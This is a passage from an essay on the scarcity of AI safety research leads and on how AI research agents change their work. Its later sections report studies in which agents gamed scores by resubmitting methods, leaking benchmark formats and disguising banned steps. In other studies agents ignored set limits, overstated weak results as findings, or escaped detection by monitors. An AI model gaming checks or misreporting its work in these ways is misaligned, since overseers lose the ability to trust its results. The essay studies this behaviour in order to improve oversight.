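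The reported scarcity may partly reflect pay. BlueDot notes that the organisations it spoke to have fewer than 50 staff and can't match salaries at big technology companies. A non-profit that can't hire a lead for $150,000 might find three good candidates at $400,000. The non-profit would still have a real problem, but the shortage would be of leads willing to work for $150,000.

A lack of funded posts is the better explanation for people with unusual agendas and for teams with headcount limits. This is compatible with Kidd's account of plentiful money if that money doesn't reach the people who could use it. According to the forum review, only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they don't have time to assess them. One funder, Coefficient Giving, probably provides well over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety, and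 it doesn't support whole categories of project. The field may therefore have money and capable leads but too few posts.

This resembles the supervision problem, because grantmakers also need enough experience to judge other people's research. An experienced researcher who leaves a lead post to become a grantmaker may create several new posts for leads.

Poor selection is the hardest explanation to test. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers can spend little time on each. According to the forum review, even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. But a high rejection rate doesn't show that selection is poor. If 6% of applicants are suitable and a programme has places for 3%, it must reject half of the suitable ones even if it makes no mistakes.

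Unfilled fellowship places are more informative. The review reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Either almost none of the rejected applicants were good enough, or the selectors failed to recognise those who were. With acceptance rates this low and so little time for each application, selectors probably miss at least some good people. Most of these applicants are junior, though, so the evidence is more relevant to the supply of future leads than to the present shortage.

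No single explanation fits all four kinds of scarce people. Growth and a lack of willing candidates probably explain much of the shortage of mentors and managers. A lack of funding and suitable posts seems to be the larger obstacle for people with new agendas. Poor selection probably matters most for juniors and for managers from other fields, since employers have the least experience judging people whose background differs from their own.

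### Data that could settle the question

Better data on vacancies, pay and hiring would help, because the three explanations predict different results.

| What to measure | Too few able people | Too few funded posts | Poor selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies for leads | Many | Few | Many |
| Pay for leads compared with contributors | Rising | Flat or falling | Probably rising |
| Time to hire | Long | Short | Long |
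| Later work of rejected finalists | Mostly weak | Often strong | Often strong |

A lack of able people and a failure to recognise them would both leave posts open for months, so vacancies and time to hire don't show which problem an organisation has. The later work of rejected finalists is the only measure in the table that does.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. About 32 (46%) had senior titles, and about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers. This fits the claim that organisations want experienced staff. But the count includes jobs outside research and treats any title containing "lead", "manager" or "chief" as senior. One company, Goodfire, had 24 of the 69 roles, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster*.

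Only 11 of the roles stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years. Most new graduates don't have that much, but someone could reach it by 30. This suggests that at least some of these employers want people who have already worked independently for a while, but don't need established scientists.

Earlier figures from a job board seem to show the opposite pattern. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reported that its board posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Most were for people with one to nine years of experience, and fewer were for senior people. The two sources cover different organisations and define seniority differently, so comparing them doesn't show that demand has shifted. Both also miss jobs that employers never advertise. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who are keen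 to hire people with many years of experience, and suspects that its board understates this demand.

Neither source shows how long employers spend searching. A job filled in a week and one that stays open for a year each count as one posting on the job board. The hiring snapshot could help, because it takes roles directly from employers' hiring systems using published rules. However, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) acknowledges that a single date can't show a trend. If the compilers repeated the count every week, they could record when each role appeared and disappeared, but they would still have to ask employers whether they had filled the role or given up.

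A long search can also have causes other than scarcity. The eight-month process for a job managing a small team was slow partly because the employer had designed it with eight stages. A long search is better evidence of scarcity if the employer interviews quickly and still finds nobody, or if several candidates turn the job down.

If the pay gap between leads and contributors widened over several years while the jobs stayed the same, it would suggest that employers were competing harder for leads. OpenAI advertises a higher salary for its technical lead than for its researchers, but that difference alone could simply reflect the lead's greater responsibility. Non-profits' salaries might stay flat even during a severe shortage, because their budgets depend on donors.

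Fellowship programmes could test their selection without waiting for employers to cooperate. They already have the names and scores of applicants who just missed a place, and two or three years later they could compare these applicants' research with that of fellows who only just got in. The fellows should be ahead, having benefited from the programme. If the rejected applicants were doing equally good work, the programme would have strong reason to think its cut-off was excluding people who could have become leads.

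## What AI agents change in the research lead's work

The shortage of research leads could change once AI agents do more of contributors' current work. The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected organisations to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and skill at directing AI systems to matter more, so many thought demand would shift towards Connectors. John Teichman commented that labs still wanted Iterators but expected AI to replace most of Iterators' skills in a few years. He said labs had started looking for Iterators who could also open up new directions or who had exceptional taste.

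This prediction assumes that agents will take over execution and that they won't take over judgement. Results from 2026 support the first assumption better than the second.

### How much execution agents have taken over

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The organisation mainly used agents for code in January, and its use of them for technical help and monitoring training runs has grown a lot since. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

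Hours of agent work measure only effort, since an agent can run all night on something useless. Agents also needed human intervention at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) reported that a few users run many agents while most use them more hesitantly.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that another internal measure, a survey on model use, provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

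### Open questions and measurable ones

In an independent test, agents could do the engineering but not the research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits, and asked for a paper good enough for a top conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

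The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But they tested them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

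Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Another run with a different model and different software failed in similar ways, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Agents did much better when people had already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents work on ten known failures, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes and received a score on several benchmarks, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

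The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so it overstates how good their method is.

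In a second comparison, more relevant to leads, thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea reached similar scores to thirty that started from the agents' own. So a lead who suggests a method for a well-measured problem may add nothing. But people had chosen the failures, validated the benchmarks and set the rules. Those choices mattered, because when agents worked to improve their score on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

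"Direction" therefore covers two abilities, choosing methods and deciding what counts as a good answer, which the MATS interviewees treated as one. Agents can already choose methods when they have a trustworthy score to improve. Kirgis's agents had to decide what counted as a good answer, and they did it badly.

### Can models judge research?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Other researchers agreed with the experienced researcher's choice 77% of the time.

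The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark includes only pairs on which one researcher felt confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Across all their initial judgements, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and after discussing the proposals in pairs they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgements that researchers still felt strongly about after the discussion. Experienced people may agree on little beyond which proposals are clearly bad.

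Other tests compare agents' choices with what researchers did. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* hid the follow-up experiments in four safety papers and asked seven models to guess them, with up to 64 guesses per attempt. Between them, the models recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper but only two of seven from another, where the other five depended on a link to a different training technique. Newer, larger models weren't reliably better than small ones. A commenter found an error in the check on whether models had seen the papers before, and the post's author conceded it. The commenter was more worried about the small number of papers.

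Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 152 papers from ICLR, another leading conference, in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* They gave the agents each paper's references and general direction, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' ideas matched the human one. The best idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average. Experiment plans scored 0.36 when the agents were given the human idea, and write-ups scored 0.65 when they were given the findings. The main runs used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a newer one might have been trained on the papers. In both tests, an agent also loses marks for a different idea that is just as good.

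Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports evidence that points the other way. In a test on moments from real research sessions, a model proposed the next step and Anthropic compared it with what the person did. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments where the right next step wasn't obvious, so the 64% may not hold for routine decisions. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64% itself.

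### Giving an agent a task

Suppose the lead of the probe project wants agents to improve the probe that detects false reports. If she told a contributor to "make the probe better", he would ask questions first, but an agent would probably start work without asking. So she has to write down much of what a colleague would have known or asked about.

Chen and colleagues' briefing is a good template. It defined each failure as a specific behaviour, named the benchmarks, gave the starting scores and listed the rules. It didn't show any test examples or mention the held-out benchmark. The lead's version might look like this.

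| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Flag reports containing a claim about tests that the coding agent knows is false |
| Score | Share of false reports caught at one false alarm per 100 honest reports, on each of four types of task |
| Starting point | The current probe catches 60% |
| Rules | No use of the test reports, and no increase in the cost of running the probe |
| Before each run | A one-page description of the method and a prediction, which the agent can't edit afterwards |
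| Before dropping an idea | A test on at least 500 real reports |
| Stop and ask if | The labels look wrong, or 20 attempts in a row bring no improvement |

She keeps a fifth type of task out of the briefing and uses it for the final test. The description written before each run also comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents had to write a short paper without results before they trained anything. This let a person understand what an agent had tried and stopped agents from inventing a reason for a method after seeing its score. She set the minimum of 500 reports because Kirgis's agents gave up good ideas after tests that were too small.

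Written rules aren't enough, though. Kirgis's agents went over the conference's page limit and ignored instructions about how long to explore. The set-up was meant to stop them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, but a second agent could waive the rule by declaring the exploration sufficient. In Chen and colleagues' study, the scoring program rejected any method whose code a monitor hadn't approved, and the operating system blocked access to the held-out data. The lead should have software enforce any rule that matters.

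### Why checking becomes the limit

Suppose a lead can properly check five results a week and her team produces five. If one in five is wrong, she finds about one error a week. Agents then raise production to 50 a week. She still checks five, so the other 45 go unchecked, and about nine of those are wrong. Over a 12-week project, that adds up to 540 unchecked results, of which roughly 108 are wrong, and she doesn't know which ones.

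The extra results are useful only if she can tell which five deserve her time, or if someone else can check the rest. Otherwise she can rely on only as many results as before.

The same limit applies to speed. If checking takes a share *s* of the time needed to get a result, and agents do everything else *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

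Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If checking was a fifth of the work and agents do the rest ten times as fast, results arrive about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the agents become, the speedup can't exceed fivefold unless checking gets faster too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

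Checking alignment research can be harder than checking code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment depends on many tasks that people can't supervise well, because nobody has a clear standard for a correct answer. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could then produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that their next system was safe.

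### Deciding which results to check

A lead who can't check everything should start where an hour of checking saves the most. Suppose a result has a probability *p* of being wrong, relying on it if it is wrong would waste *c* working days, and checking it takes *h* hours. She can rank results by

*p* × *c* / *h*

Suppose one result would lead the company to run the probe on all its agents. The result has a 10% chance of being wrong, would waste 60 days if it were, and takes four hours to check, so it scores 1.5 (0.1 × 60 ÷ 4). An odd side finding has a 40% chance of being wrong, but an error would waste only one day, and checking takes an hour. It scores 0.4 and can wait, even though it is four times as likely to be wrong.

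She should always retest the winner of a long search on new data. Suppose 150 versions of the probe all really catch 60% of false reports, and the agents score each version on its own sample of 200 false reports. By luck alone, the best one will appear to catch about 69%.

Agents may exploit this luck on purpose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score. In other runs, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a step the rules banned. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

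The lead should pick some results to check at random, or they will never learn how often the unremarkable ones are wrong. The lead can't learn much from one week's sample. If a fifth of the results are wrong, five random checks will all come out clean about a third of the time, while two random checks a week for 12 weeks will all come out clean less than 1% of the time.

AI reviewers can help her check more. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. A lead can use AI reviewers to collect objections and then decide for herself which ones matter. She shouldn't rely on their verdicts yet. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

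### Will judgement stay scarce?

On one view, agents make good leads more valuable, because each decision about direction now controls much more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If research is similar, agents will help an experienced lead more than a novice. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher guesses that 6 to 12 months of better tools, with no better models, could make their own line of research three to five times as fast as it was a year earlier. At that speed, a bad choice of direction would also produce three to five times as many useless results in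 the same time.

The other view is that this advantage is temporary because agents will acquire judgement too. Models improved on Anthropic's next-step test within months, and Fable 5's score on *TASTE* rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Agents might not need to match a good lead's judgement. An agent that can try 150 methods in two days can still find a good one if most of its choices are bad, as long as there is a reliable way to pick out the best.

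The two views differ mainly on whether developers can train judgement without a reliable score. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a dependable AI judge of research could supply such a score, and that training against it might bring quick progress. But a judge needs something to learn from, and the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other only about half the time overall. A model trained on their preferences might learn what is fashionable in the field rather than what turns out to be important.

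For the next year or two, the first view seems more likely to be right about choosing problems and deciding what counts as evidence, and the second about choosing methods. A contributor who hopes to lead should be wary of relying on a talent for clever methods.

Even if judgement becomes more valuable, organisations may not hire more leads. None of these studies measured hiring, so the expected shift towards Connectors remains untested. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself in a scenario where people keep control of direction and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Such a company would need only a few leads, though they would have to be excellent.

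### How juniors will learn

Junior researchers have usually developed taste by running many experiments themselves and working out why they failed. If agents run the experiments, juniors may not get this practice. MATS Research heard that experienced engineers notice and fix an agent's badly designed code, while juniors often build on it until someone has to rewrite everything. The experienced engineers learned to spot bad code by writing a lot of it.

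Agents could also speed up some of the learning. If they cut a three-month project to three weeks, a junior researcher would see ten outcomes in about seven months instead of two and a half years. But she wouldn't find out any sooner whether other people used the results, and judging that is the part of taste that takes longest to learn.

A lead can organise the work so that juniors still get practice, though these ideas are untested. A junior could run the first experiment of each kind by hand before giving the rest to agents. She could also write the briefing, predict the result and choose which of the agents' findings to check. The lead could discuss those choices with her.

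The lead could also take ten agent-written reports, plant an error in each of three, and ask the junior to find the errors. The lead should count false alarms too, because someone who flags all ten will catch every error without understanding any of the reports.

The procedure behind *TASTE* would also make a good exercise. Researchers spent 90 minutes rating 15 proposals alone, then an hour discussing their disagreements in pairs. An agent can write as many proposals as a junior researcher has time to rate. A senior researcher's reasons for disagreeing with her will probably teach her more than the scores.

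It is less clear who will pay for this training. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while their agents cost about $4 an hour to run. An organisation that replaces its juniors with agents will save money now but have nobody to promote in five years. It may accept that, because the juniors it trains can leave for other employers. Fellowships have a stronger reason to keep training people, because their funders pay for it. But they will need to assess what fellows can check and decide on their own, because agents can now do much of the work that goes into a paper.
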